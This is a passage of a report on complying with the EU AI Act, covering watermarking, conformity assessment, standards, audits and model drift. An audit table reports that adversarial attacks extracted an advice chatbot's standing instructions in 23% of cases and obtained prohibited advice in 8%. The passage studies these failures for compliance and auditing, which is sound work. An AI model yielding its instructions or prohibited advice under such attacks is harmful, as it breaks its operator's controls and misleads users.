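Recital 12's treatment of corrections takes into account how a system is released. A company that runs its generator on its own website can monitor misuse and update the system for every user at once, but nobody can do this for downloaded copies of an open-source system. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-source systems. It is unclear whether removing a separate filter from a downloaded system is a "significant technical modification". If it is not, the provider would have to rely mainly on safeguards inside the model, such as data cleaning and refusal training.

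### Testing for child sexual abuse material

Testers can work with consenting volunteers to check whether a system produces intimate images of adults, but they have no equivalent option for child sexual abuse material. Producing or possessing this material is generally a crime, which can extend to wholly synthetic images. A tester who generates such an image may therefore have committed an offence.

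Under Recital 13, the ban does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defence. The term comes from the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which requires states to punish certain acts only when somebody commits them without right. The exception includes "red-teaming and evaluation activities" that assess a system's compliance with the ban, as well as the work of authorities that investigate crimes.

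This protects testers less than it appears to. The exception in point (bb) depends on national law, and a recital cannot create a criminal defence that a member state has not provided. According to recital 15, the ban also does not prevent prosecution under other laws. A company with testers in one country and servers in another may have to check the law in both. National courts might interpret their own defences in light of recital 13, but a provider would be unwise to rely on this without legal advice.

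A provider can gather some evidence without creating any prohibited image. It can disconnect the image generator and test whether the guardrail stops requests for prohibited images. It can also check how well its classifier estimates age in lawful photographs, and examine how it cleaned its training data. None of these checks shows what the complete system would produce if a request got past the guardrail, so the evidence is likely to be weakest for the most serious harm the ban covers.

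### The duty to mark AI output

When someone reports an abusive image, a provider first has to find out whether its own system made it, and a mark in the image can help. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. This duty covers harmless content too.

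Providers of systems released before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking requirement, a month longer than the European Parliament had proposed. The amendment did not postpone deployers' separate duty to disclose deepfakes, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reprints the exceptions to the marking duty, which cover systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied, and certain uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. The European Commission's July guidelines on Article 50 (2026) also exclude source code, very short outputs such as single words, and messages between machines that no person sees.

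The CV-screening assistant's score is such a short output. Its written explanation is synthetic text that a recruiter reads, so the firm would have to mark it unless one of the Commission's exceptions for business-to-business applications covers it.

The European Commission treats marking and detection as separate requirements, so a provider that embeds an excellent watermark but offers no way to detect it has not complied. A provider may use a marking method supplied by the model's developer, but must still be able to show that its own product complies.

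### What the code of practice asks

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns the duty into more specific commitments. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. Providers that have not signed have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

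For images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs, signatories normally use at least two layers of marking. The first is digitally signed metadata, a tamper-evident record attached to the file. The second is an imperceptible watermark in the content. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Under the code, signatories should add one only if the text is longer than 200 tokens, so a brief explanation from the CV-screening assistant would probably not need one.

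A simple design shows why length matters. For each new token, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. The detector counts how many of the n tokens come from the favoured half (g) and compares this with the 50% it would expect by chance:

z = (g − n/2) ÷ √(n/4)

If 60% of the tokens come from the favoured half, the z-score is 2.8 for 200 tokens and 6.3 for 1,000. Unmarked text would reach 2.8 by chance about once in 400 cases, and 6.3 less than once in a billion. If an editor rewrites half of the longer text, the favoured share falls to about 55% and the z-score to 3.2. Because of this weakness, signatories may restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and authorities.

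### Testing detection and survival

Signatories must test their marking in realistic conditions before release and regularly afterwards. Bontcheva and colleagues distinguish reliability (how accurately the detector works on unaltered content) from robustness (how well it works after someone edits or attacks the content). The edits they list include compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. The following invented example shows results a provider might report for 1,000 marked images.

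| Treatment | Valid metadata found | Watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.8% |
| Compression | 62% | 99% |
| Cropping | 55% | 96% |
| Screenshot | 0% | 94% |
| Printing and scanning | 0% | 71% |

A screenshot is a new file, so the original metadata are lost and only the watermark can survive. Under the code, the layers are assessed together, so a provider does not fail merely because the metadata are lost.

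The provider also has to test the detector on unmarked content, including the output of other companies' systems, because a detector that reported a mark in every image would score 100% throughout the table. Even a low rate of false alarms can matter. If a newspaper checked 10,000 screenshots, of which 100 came from the provider's system, and the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others, it would produce about 50 false alerts and 94 correct ones, so roughly a third of its alerts would be false.

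Signatories must also assess deliberate attacks, including attempts to remove a mark or copy it onto other content. A copied mark could make a genuine photograph look AI-generated, which might help someone dismiss real evidence.

The code requires low error rates but sets no numerical limit. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories use internal ones and good industry practice, so two providers can both report that 95% of marks survive cropping even if one cropped its images far more than the other. An assessor would need the exact settings and the test images to compare the results. A company that builds on another's model may rely on the supplier's tests, but it should check that its own product does not damage the mark, for example by converting the file.

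Signatories must offer their detectors free of charge, though smaller signatories may charge heavy users if the service is expensive to run. At first, a detector may recognise only its own provider's watermarks, so a negative result does not show that a person made the image. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the content that indicates which detector to use.

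## How evidence becomes proof of conformity

Even with good test results, a provider must complete a conformity assessment before releasing a high-risk system. The assessment compares the provider's evidence with the Act's requirements. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and, for most uses in Annex III, registers the system in an EU database. These steps apply only to systems, so the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples needs no CE marking, however risky it is.

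No provider has to take these steps before December 2027, but the route to release affects what evidence it should be collecting now.

### Who assesses which product

Article 43 assigns each type of product to a procedure.

| Product | Procedure | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
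| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | A notified body, or a market surveillance authority if the system is for police, migration or asylum authorities or EU institutions |
| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys | The procedure in the relevant product law | Depends on that law |

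The maker of the CV-screening assistant therefore assesses its own product. Biometrics is the only area in Annex III that can require an outside assessor. It covers remote identification of people, categorisation by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. A generative product could fall into this area if, for example, a call centre used a voice model to judge whether customers were angry.

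For now, a biometric provider would have to use a notified body instead of assessing itself. It may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and the EU has not yet adopted any that cover those requirements.

Outside assessment is rare because, according to a recital of the 2024 Act, professional certifiers are experienced in product safety, and a hiring tool poses different kinds of risk. The legislators therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase".

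### Self-assessment under Annex VI

Annex VI requires the provider to verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examine the technical file to see whether the system meets the requirements, and check that its development process and post-release monitoring plan match the file.

The last check is whether the version about to go on sale matches the risk file. The screening firm states in that file that the assistant removes employment dates before sending a CV to the model. Whoever carries out the assessment should confirm that this version does so, because a developer may have switched the function off to fix a fault.

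Annex VI does not require new tests, a separate report or an assessor from outside the development team. A firm that spends an afternoon on the procedure could sign the same declaration as one that spends three months.

### Assessment by a notified body under Annex VII

Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice, which examines the quality management system and the technical file. The notified body can obtain full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires it. It can demand further evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only if other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

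These powers are designed for a provider that has the data and the model. A company that builds on a model through an API has neither, so its written agreement with the supplier would have to give the assessor access. If the assessor finds the training data inadequate, the Act requires the provider to retrain the system before applying again. The company can repeat its own fine-tuning, but if the fault is in the data used to train the original model, it would probably have to change suppliers.

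A successful provider receives a certificate valid for up to four years for Annex III uses and up to five for regulated products. The notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management system.

Notified bodies must be independent of the providers they assess, may not advise them, and need staff who know the relevant kind of AI. The 2026 amendment added Annex XIV, a list of codes that defines what each body may assess. According to recital 43, some codes refer to product laws, others to biometric uses, and others to the underlying technology. A body that wanted to assess the call centre's voice model would need the codes for both generative AI and emotion recognition. This is sensible, because experience in testing face recognition does not teach an assessor how to test a language model.

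Article 75(1e), also added by the amendment, makes the Commission responsible for assessing systems before release if they need an outside assessment and the AI Office supervises them. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

A model company that sold an emotion-recognition product based on its own model would therefore need the Commission to assess it. The company could not choose a lenient assessor, but the Commission would later supervise a product it had approved. The AI Office would also oversee a hiring tool from the same company, but the company would assess that tool itself because hiring tools need no outside assessment.

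### Regulated products

For AI in a regulated product, Article 43(3) adds the Act's requirements to the assessment that the product law already requires, so the manufacturer does not need a separate AI certificate. The assessment must cover the quality management system, and the notified body has the same powers over data, tests and models as under Annex VII.

Some product laws, such as EU toy law, let manufacturers avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), the maker of a talking toy with a high-risk AI component could still use this option, but only if it also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Until those standards or specifications exist, a notified body has to assess the toy.

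The amendment also lets notified bodies under product law assess AI before they are designated under the Act, if their existing notification shows that they meet certain conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. According to recital 18, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. It would then end about half a year before the duties for regulated products begin in August 2028, and so help only manufacturers that seek an assessment early. However, Article 43(3) sets a deadline for the application but no end date for the power, so it could be read as letting the power last longer.

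A system that is both part of a regulated product and listed in Annex III follows the product law, so a biometric function in a medical device goes through only one procedure.

### The declaration, the CE marking and the register

After the assessment, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity. In it, the provider takes sole responsibility for stating that the system complies with the Act and, if it processes personal data, with EU data protection law. The declaration also lists the standards used, any notified body involved, and the name and function of the person who signed it. The provider must keep the declaration for ten years.

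The CE marking then shows users that the provider has made this declaration. Software can carry a digital marking if people can easily access it through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the letters "CE". The screening assistant will have no such number, so a careful employer could tell that nobody outside the firm had to approve it.

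Before release, the firm must also register itself and the assistant in the EU database. For hiring tools, the entry is public and includes the declaration and the instructions for use. Article 15 requires providers to state accuracy levels in those instructions, so a researcher or a rejected applicant could read the levels the firm declared. The technical file and its test logs remain confidential.

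### What a harmonised standard adds

A provider that uses its own method must explain why it meets the Act's requirements. A provider that follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal benefits from the presumption of conformity in Article 40, which the European Commission restates in its request for the AI standards.

An authority can still rebut the presumption, for example with tests showing that the product does not meet the requirements despite following the standard. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a provider that follows a standard on logging is not presumed to meet the requirements on bias.

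CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and publishes a reference to it if it accurately reflects the law. Under Article 40, a standard therefore has no legal effect until that reference is published.

So far, one standard has completed this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286, on quality management, in July. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the standard as adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal on 14 October. According to the cover pages of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the drafts for risk management and logging went out in May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national members and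 others comment. None of the drafts in the table appears to have become a published standard by early December.

| Document | Subject | Related article | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published and cited |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft, enquiry from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness: logging | 12 | Draft, enquiry from May 2026 |
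| Further work on trustworthiness | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Draft |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | 10 | Draft |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 | Draft |

EN 18286 is a standard on company procedures, so CEN-CENELEC overstated its effect in writing that it "changes everything". The screening firm can use the standard to organise its tests, reviews and records and to help with the first check in Annex VI, but not to show that the assistant's scores are fair.

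Even the legal effect of EN 18286 is slightly uncertain. Article 40(1) creates a presumption of conformity for the product requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3. The amendment added a passage to Article 40(2) about standards that give a presumption for both sections, so the legislators evidently assumed the presumption extends to Section 3. An authority is unlikely to argue otherwise once the Commission has cited the standard.

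EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be cited in mid-2027, about half a year before the first high-risk duties apply. That would leave firms little time to design their tests around the standard. The estimate also assumes that risk management is no harder to agree on than quality management.

CEN-CENELEC is speeding up the standards partly by allowing drafts that receive a positive result in the enquiry to skip the formal vote, according to its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). JTC 21 then deals with the comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC called this exceptional and temporary, but it means providers may get a presumption of conformity from a text whose known faults the committee has not yet corrected.

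The drafting process also matters because the Act leaves so much open. If the standard on bias favours one fairness metric, that choice will influence products across the EU, although no parliament voted on it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the process was. In November 2026 she asked it to ensure more openness from the standards organisations (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

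If standards do not arrive, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which are technical rules that carry the same presumption of conformity. A recital reproduced by Springlex, an unofficial online edition of the Act, lists delays, failure to follow the Commission's request and insufficient attention to fundamental rights as possible reasons for doing so. Under the same recital, the Commission should first consider whether a delay is due to technical complexity. A provider that departs from common specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission does not appear to have adopted any common specifications yet.

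The Act contains a few other shortcuts. Article 42 presumes that a system meets Article 10(4) if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting in which people will use it. This nearly repeats the requirement, so it is unlikely to save the screening firm much work. Under a new paragraph, which is more useful, a high-risk system also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets the relevant conditions there.

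### Certificates, audits and codes without a presumption

Many companies already hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a December 2023 international standard for managing AI. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that this standard was not fully aligned with the Act. It is not one of the EU's harmonised standards, so a certificate creates no presumption of conformity. Certification covers how a company manages AI, and the company could be certified even if the assistant's scores were badly biased.

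A certified company can still reuse much of its work. Its records of internal reviews may help show that it complies with Article 17, and an assessor can check them against EN 18286 point by point.

Private audits have no fixed legal effect under the Act either. An American vendor might offer the audit that New York City's hiring law requires, which compares selection rates by sex and ethnic group. The results could be useful evidence if they come from the version on sale and from similar jobs, but the ethnic categories are American and the audit covers only a small part of what the Act requires. A provider that presents a private audit should be able to say who paid for it, what the auditor could inspect, and which findings the provider was allowed to remove.

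Providers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance to the AI Office because the Commission has assessed the Code as adequate. But the European Union's legislators state in recital 41 that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity, so the Office can still ask whether a company's particular measures satisfy the Act. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through an implementing act. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard for models, companies that follow it will have stronger protection than those that follow the Code.

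### Building the argument

Without standards on bias, data or accuracy, the screening firm has to make its own argument for conformity. It needs to connect each legal requirement to a specific claim, the test behind the claim, the result, its limits and a person responsible for it. The table does this for three requirements, using the invented figures from the earlier examples.

| | Risk management (Article 9) | Representative data (Article 10) | Accuracy (Article 15) |
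|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | An 18-month gap in employment pushes fewer than 3% of top-ten applicants out of the top ten. | The fine-tuning data represent applicants for technical and administrative jobs in Germany and Austria. | Fewer than 1% of explanations credit an applicant with a qualification that the CV does not mention. |
| Test | Score 400 CVs with and without the gap, after fixing the 3% limit. | Compare 100,000 old applications with customers' current applicants. | Check 300 explanations by hand, each for a different CV. |
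| Result | 4 of 400 (1%), with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.5% | Austria: 2% of the data, 15% of expected applicants. Women aged 50 or over: 0.9% and 8%. | No errors, with an upper limit just under 1% at 95% confidence |
| Conclusion | Supported | Not supported | Supported, but only just |
| Limits | Covers one length of gap and one version of the assistant. | Does not cover the data behind the supplier's model. | Does not count other errors, such as wrong dates or unfair emphasis. |
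| Responsible person | Head of product | Data manager | Quality manager |

Given the middle column, the firm should not sign the declaration until it has closed both gaps. Limiting sales to Germany would deal only with the Austrian gap. Rewriting the claim as "the data are broadly representative" would only hide the problem.

A supported claim also covers much less than the requirement it falls under. Article 9 covers all reasonably foreseeable risks, so the firm needs a row for each risk it has identified and an explanation of how it searched for others. An assessor will often learn more by looking for missing rows than by repeating the calculation in an existing one.

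More rows also mean more chances of error, just as many comparisons in a bias test produce false alarms. With 20 independent results at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 64%. The declaration states that the system complies and has no place for this uncertainty, so the limits have to remain visible in the file behind it.

The firm could find missing rows by using the mapping by Buscemi and colleagues, who divided the Act's duties for high-risk systems into eleven groups. Seven follow the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They split each group into smaller requirements and matched these with verification methods from standards, audit manuals and research papers. They labelled each method as either a control, which checks a process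 or safeguard, or a test, which measures behaviour.

These labels show where a file is weak. All seven methods that Buscemi and colleagues list for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that a person can take over from the system at any time. The screening assistant passes this check easily because a recruiter can always ignore a score. The firm would have to add a behavioural test to find out whether recruiters ever do.

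For robustness, five of the seven methods are tests, but several involve only checking whether someone has carried out a test. An assessor could mark adversarial testing as done after the provider had made only ten weak attempts. The mapping also sets no pass marks and is presented as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. It can help a firm decide what to examine, but the firm still has to choose and defend its own limits.

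### Should providers assess themselves?

The obvious objection to self-assessment is that the provider profits if the system passes. In the table above, the head of product vouches for the risk test, although a failed test would delay their own product. Choices that look technical, such as the length of the employment gap or the 3% limit, can also decide whether the product passes.

Outside assessment reduces this conflict but does not remove it, because the provider usually chooses and pays the notified body. To keep providers from applying to several bodies until one approves, the Act requires them to declare that they have not made the same application to another notified body. Notified bodies must also tell each other about refusals.

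Certification has failed to catch fraud in medical devices. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced inspections or examine devices, but did require them to act on signs of a problem. EU law now requires unannounced audits of medical device manufacturers. An AI assessor who reads only the provider's file could be deceived in the same way, so the power to run tests directly is the most valuable part of Annex VII.

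Supporters of self-assessment can point to the cost of outside assessment and the shortage of assessors. A small firm would have to pay for an assessment before earning anything from its product. EU legislators cited the late creation of national conformity assessment frameworks as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. In 2023, the EU also extended the deadlines for existing medical devices by several years, partly because notified bodies could not process enough applications. A similar backlog would be likely if every hiring and credit-scoring tool needed a certificate by December 2027.

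They can also argue that the methods are immature. Without a standard on bias, two notified bodies could reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant, and a certificate would make an uncertain judgement look official. This is a good reason to be cautious about certificates, but a poor reason to leave the judgement to the provider, which faces the same uncertainty and has an incentive to resolve it in its own favour.

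For hiring tools, the shortage of assessors is probably the stronger reason to accept self-assessment at first. A provider can reduce the conflict of interest by having someone outside the product team set the limits and sign the results, or by paying an outsider to repeat the few tests its case depends on. Repeating the test on 400 CVs would cost far less than a full certification.

Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend Annex VII to the other uses in Annex III through a delegated act, without a new law. It must consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm and whether enough notified bodies are available. The effect of self-assessment will be hard to judge because providers keep their assessments confidential and have little reason to report a lenient one. The Commission will therefore depend on what the authorities find when they inspect products already on sale.

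## Audits and trials of real systems

A product that passed its tests may later behave differently because its documents, instructions or users have changed. Companies rarely publish tests of products already in use, so the public evidence is mainly a few case reports, government pilots and experience with a New York City law on hiring tools.

### Forty-three automated checks on two products

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) translated the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its marking duty into 43 checks that software can run before each update and during use. They applied the checks to two generative products and compared the findings with those of a manual audit by lawyers and engineers.

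The first product is a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field. Paul and Nandy classify it as high-risk under the Annex III entry on creditworthiness. The chatbot handles 12,000 questions a day. For each one, it searches 84,000 documents and sends relevant passages to a fine-tuned model, which writes the answer. The manual audit and the automated checks found the same eight problems.

| Subject | Finding |
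|---|---|
| Document index | The company rebuilt it regularly without reassessing the chatbot. |
| Randomness | Two identical questions could get contradictory advice, and the logs could not explain why. |
| Human review | Staff checked 50 of the 12,000 daily answers. |
| Adversarial testing | The company had done none. In a test with 200 attacks, 23% extracted the chatbot's standing instructions and 8% obtained prohibited advice. |
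| Fine-tuning data | A third of the 42,000 examples came from a contractor with no documented quality process. |
| Demographic bias | The company had not tested for it. Three of eight text features varied with the user's apparent background. |
| Risk register | None of its 14 risks covered the model's ability, gained through fine-tuning, to reason through several regulatory steps. |
| Standing instructions | The company changed them three times in eight weeks without a compliance review. |

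Some of these findings depend on how the auditor defines the target. For human review, the check required a sample large enough to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence, and it rated 50 answers as far too few. That rating is right if the company wants to estimate its error rate to within 5 percentage points, which takes about 385 answers. But 59 answers are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error when 5% of answers are wrong.

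For the bias test, Paul and Nandy used 500 queries that varied only in what they implied about the user. Their method covers age, income, region or nationality, and sex. They scored eight features of each answer:

- how favourable the advice is
- the balance between warnings and opportunities
- how much the answer hedges
- how strongly it urges the user to act
- its reading level
- the number of claims per 100 tokens
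- how often it adds disclaimers or refuses
- how many explicit figures it gives

Three features showed statistically significant differences, even after correcting for the eight comparisons. The differences were clearest in the balance between warnings and opportunities and in how strongly the chatbot urged users to act.

These differences are harder to interpret than a score that changes with an applicant's name. A good adviser may warn someone on a low income more strongly about a risky product, so a difference by income is not necessarily unfair. Paul and Nandy do not report which characteristic caused the differences or how large they were.

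The second product writes 3,500 marketing texts a day. The checks and the manual audit found the same four problems. The texts carried no machine-readable mark, descriptions of beauty products varied with demographic cues, and the company had not recorded which customer groups or contexts its fine-tuning texts over-represented. Fourth, the product's safety filter blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful outputs but let through 34% of subtly misleading claims in a test with 150 prompts.

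Only the missing mark breaches a duty that applies to the text generator. Paul and Nandy link the other three problems to Articles 10, 11 and 15, which apply only to high-risk systems, and they do not classify the generator as high-risk.

### How far the two audits agree

The automated checks cut the chatbot audit from 72 hours of work to 18. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures the software had flagged. Paul and Nandy do not separately report the time needed to write the checks, choose the thresholds and prepare the test questions, so a company's first audit might save much less.

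The matching results suggest that software can find the same problems as a careful manual audit. Both methods could still have missed the same faults, which the comparison would not reveal. The study also covers only two products and does not report how many false alarms the checks raised.

The companies had not flagged any of the twelve problems in their existing documentation. Forster and colleagues also cite earlier work in which technical tests during an audit revealed poor performance for subgroups, which a review of documents alone might have missed.

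Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their findings rest on their own reading of the Act. They describe three of the problems as "penalty-triggering": the chatbot's lack of human oversight, its lack of continuous risk management, and the text generator's missing mark. When they wrote, the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The amendment has since moved that date to December 2027, so the chatbot's two problems cannot yet lead to a fine under the Act. The missing mark could lead to a fine only from 2 December 2026, when the grace period for generative systems released before August ended.

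### How a product drifts

The company behind the chatbot rebuilt its document index three times in six weeks. Over that period, the share of answers containing invented or false statements (hallucinations) rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. If those questions are typical, faulty answers rose from about 380 to about 850 a day. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval is about 1.2 to 6.6 percentage points even if we treat the two rounds as independent samples.

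The cause is less certain because the company also edited the chatbot's standing instructions three times in eight weeks. Those edits may have contributed if the two periods overlapped. The company could find out by testing the old index with the new instructions and the new index with the old ones.

Rebuilding an index changes what the model reads but not the model itself, so a company that repeats its tests only when it changes the model would miss the resulting drift. It could also miss drift that happens in small steps. An error rate that rises by 0.3 percentage points a week goes from 3.2% to 7.1% in 13 weeks, although no single week's rise looks alarming. The company should therefore compare each new version with the one it originally assessed, as well as with last week's.

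Drift can also start outside the product. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many older patients, who differ from those in the training data. The provider retrains the system every night for about a month and adds new fairness rules and explanations, while the hospital's engineers make changes of their own. Accuracy stays stable, so the system would pass an audit that measured only accuracy, even though doctors notice that the explanations have become useless.

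### Which changes require a new assessment?

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

Paul and Nandy argue that a rebuilt index does not clearly meet this definition because the model's weights stay the same. But the definition covers changes to an AI system and does not mention weights. An unplanned rebuild that pushes the error rate above the level the provider declared affects compliance with Article 15, so the provider would need a new assessment.

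Recital 128 covers more changes than the article does, because it applies to any change that "may affect" compliance, while the article applies only if compliance "is affected". The article lets a provider test a change before deciding whether it needs a new assessment, but the recital might require one even if the tests show no problem. The article takes precedence, but a cautious provider would at least test every change that could plausibly affect compliance.

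The recital exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and assessed at the start. A plan containing only "we will update the documents every week" is therefore unlikely to be enough. The plan should state what may change, which tests the provider will repeat and which results it will accept.

| Change | Planned? | Effect | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Yes, with tests and limits | All results stay within the limits | Probably not |
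| The supplier updates the model | Yes, with tests and limits | The gap between men and women exceeds the limit | Yes, if the firm still wants to use the update |
| The firm tells the assistant to reward uninterrupted employment | No | More applicants with gaps drop out of the top ten than the risk file allows | Yes |
| The firm corrects a spelling mistake in a menu | No | None | No |
| The firm starts selling the assistant for decisions on promotion | No | The intended purpose changes | Yes |

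Ferrario proposes a more systematic test, under which a system remains the same if its purpose, its requirements for working properly and how well it meets them do not change. The test works well for the chatbot, which counts as a new system because its performance fell, even though its purpose and requirements did not change. Taken literally, however, the test is too strict, since a more accurate version would also count as a new system. A provider could solve this by setting a tolerance range, but it would then be choosing its own limit again.

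Ferrario also points out that the Act contains no criterion for when two copies in use at the same time count as the same system. In the hospital example, the provider has sold licences to twelve institutions. If engineers at one hospital modify their copy, testing that copy may provide little evidence about the others. The screening firm faces the same problem if each employer can add its own instructions. It would need to test the most common configurations and limit what employers can change.

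The AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the think tank CERRE.

### Continuous auditing

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), published by the European standards organisation ETSI, describes a method for auditing AI systems continuously. In a traditional audit, people collect evidence over a limited period and then write a report. Under ETSI's method, a company first translates each requirement into a metric and a threshold. Software then takes measurements throughout the system's life, compares them with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. If a result misses its threshold, the company corrects the fault, and the next measurements show whether the correction worked.

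The ETSI specification allows for self-assessment, third-party assessment and certification. ETSI acknowledges that the Act does not require continuous auditing, but ETSI expects future harmonised standards to require something similar. Following the specification does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

Paul and Nandy note that ETSI defines no triggers specific to language models, and they propose some. Depending on the change, the company would repeat its robustness tests within four hours, add a manual review within 48 hours, or carry out a full reassessment. They detect changes in the document index by comparing its digital fingerprint with the one recorded at the last assessment. Even an added comma changes the fingerprint, so this method can't distinguish important changes from trivial ones.

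Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) showed that the method is technically feasible by building a proof of concept for a system that answers questions about medical images. But frequent testing makes false alarms likely. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%. A company that gets used to false alarms may ignore a real failure, so it should confirm each failure on new questions before acting.

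A fixed set of questions also becomes less useful over time, because developers learn to fix the answers to those questions and new documents raise topics that the set does not cover. The company could keep some questions unchanged for comparison and replace the rest regularly.

The deletion rule in Article 4a makes it harder to monitor bias continuously, but the screening firm could repeat a test with invented CVs every week.

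### Mandatory bias audits in New York City

Unlike the AI Act, New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit every year when employers rely heavily on an automated tool for hiring or promotion. The city began to enforce the law in July 2023. Employers must also publish a summary that compares results by sex and ethnic group, and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum score, so employers can keep using a tool that does poorly.

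In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tool is covered. An employer without a report may be violating the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered because people make the real decision.

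The quality of the audits is also uncertain. Nearly all the published reports showed selection-rate ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that auditors had trouble obtaining data and disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

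The AI Act closes part of this gap. A hiring tool that ranks applicants remains high-risk even if a recruiter can override it, and a provider that claims an exception under Article 6(3) must register that claim. An outsider can therefore see some of the decisions that New York employers make privately. But a provider that believes its product falls outside Annex III altogether does not register it, and the Act does not require any provider to publish a bias audit.

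### Where field and laboratory results differ

The New York reports look more reassuring than some of the laboratory experiments, but they may be compatible. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. If it had invited 50% of the applicants with White names, the ratio of invitation rates would have been about 0.96, which would look harmless in a New York report. If it had invited only 8%, the same gap would have produced a ratio of about 0.74. Auditors should therefore report both the gap and the ratio.

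The results for free text vary more. Nghiem and colleagues found that the average tone of CV summaries hardly depended on the applicant's name, whereas the advisory chatbot changed its warnings and recommendations with the user's apparent background. This may be because a summary has to stay close to the CV, while an adviser has more freedom. Some of the cues given to the chatbot may also have been relevant to the advice. A provider should not assume that a model that treats people alike when summarising their CVs will also do so when giving advice.

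The field evidence on safety filters supports the criticism of simple benchmarks. The marketing product's filter would have done very well in a test of obviously harmful text, but it missed a third of the subtle cases.

None of this work followed users to see what happened to them. Tests can detect wrong answers, but not whether a customer loses money by following them. Sandboxes and real-world trials could provide better evidence, but the first pilots did not.

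### Regulatory sandboxes

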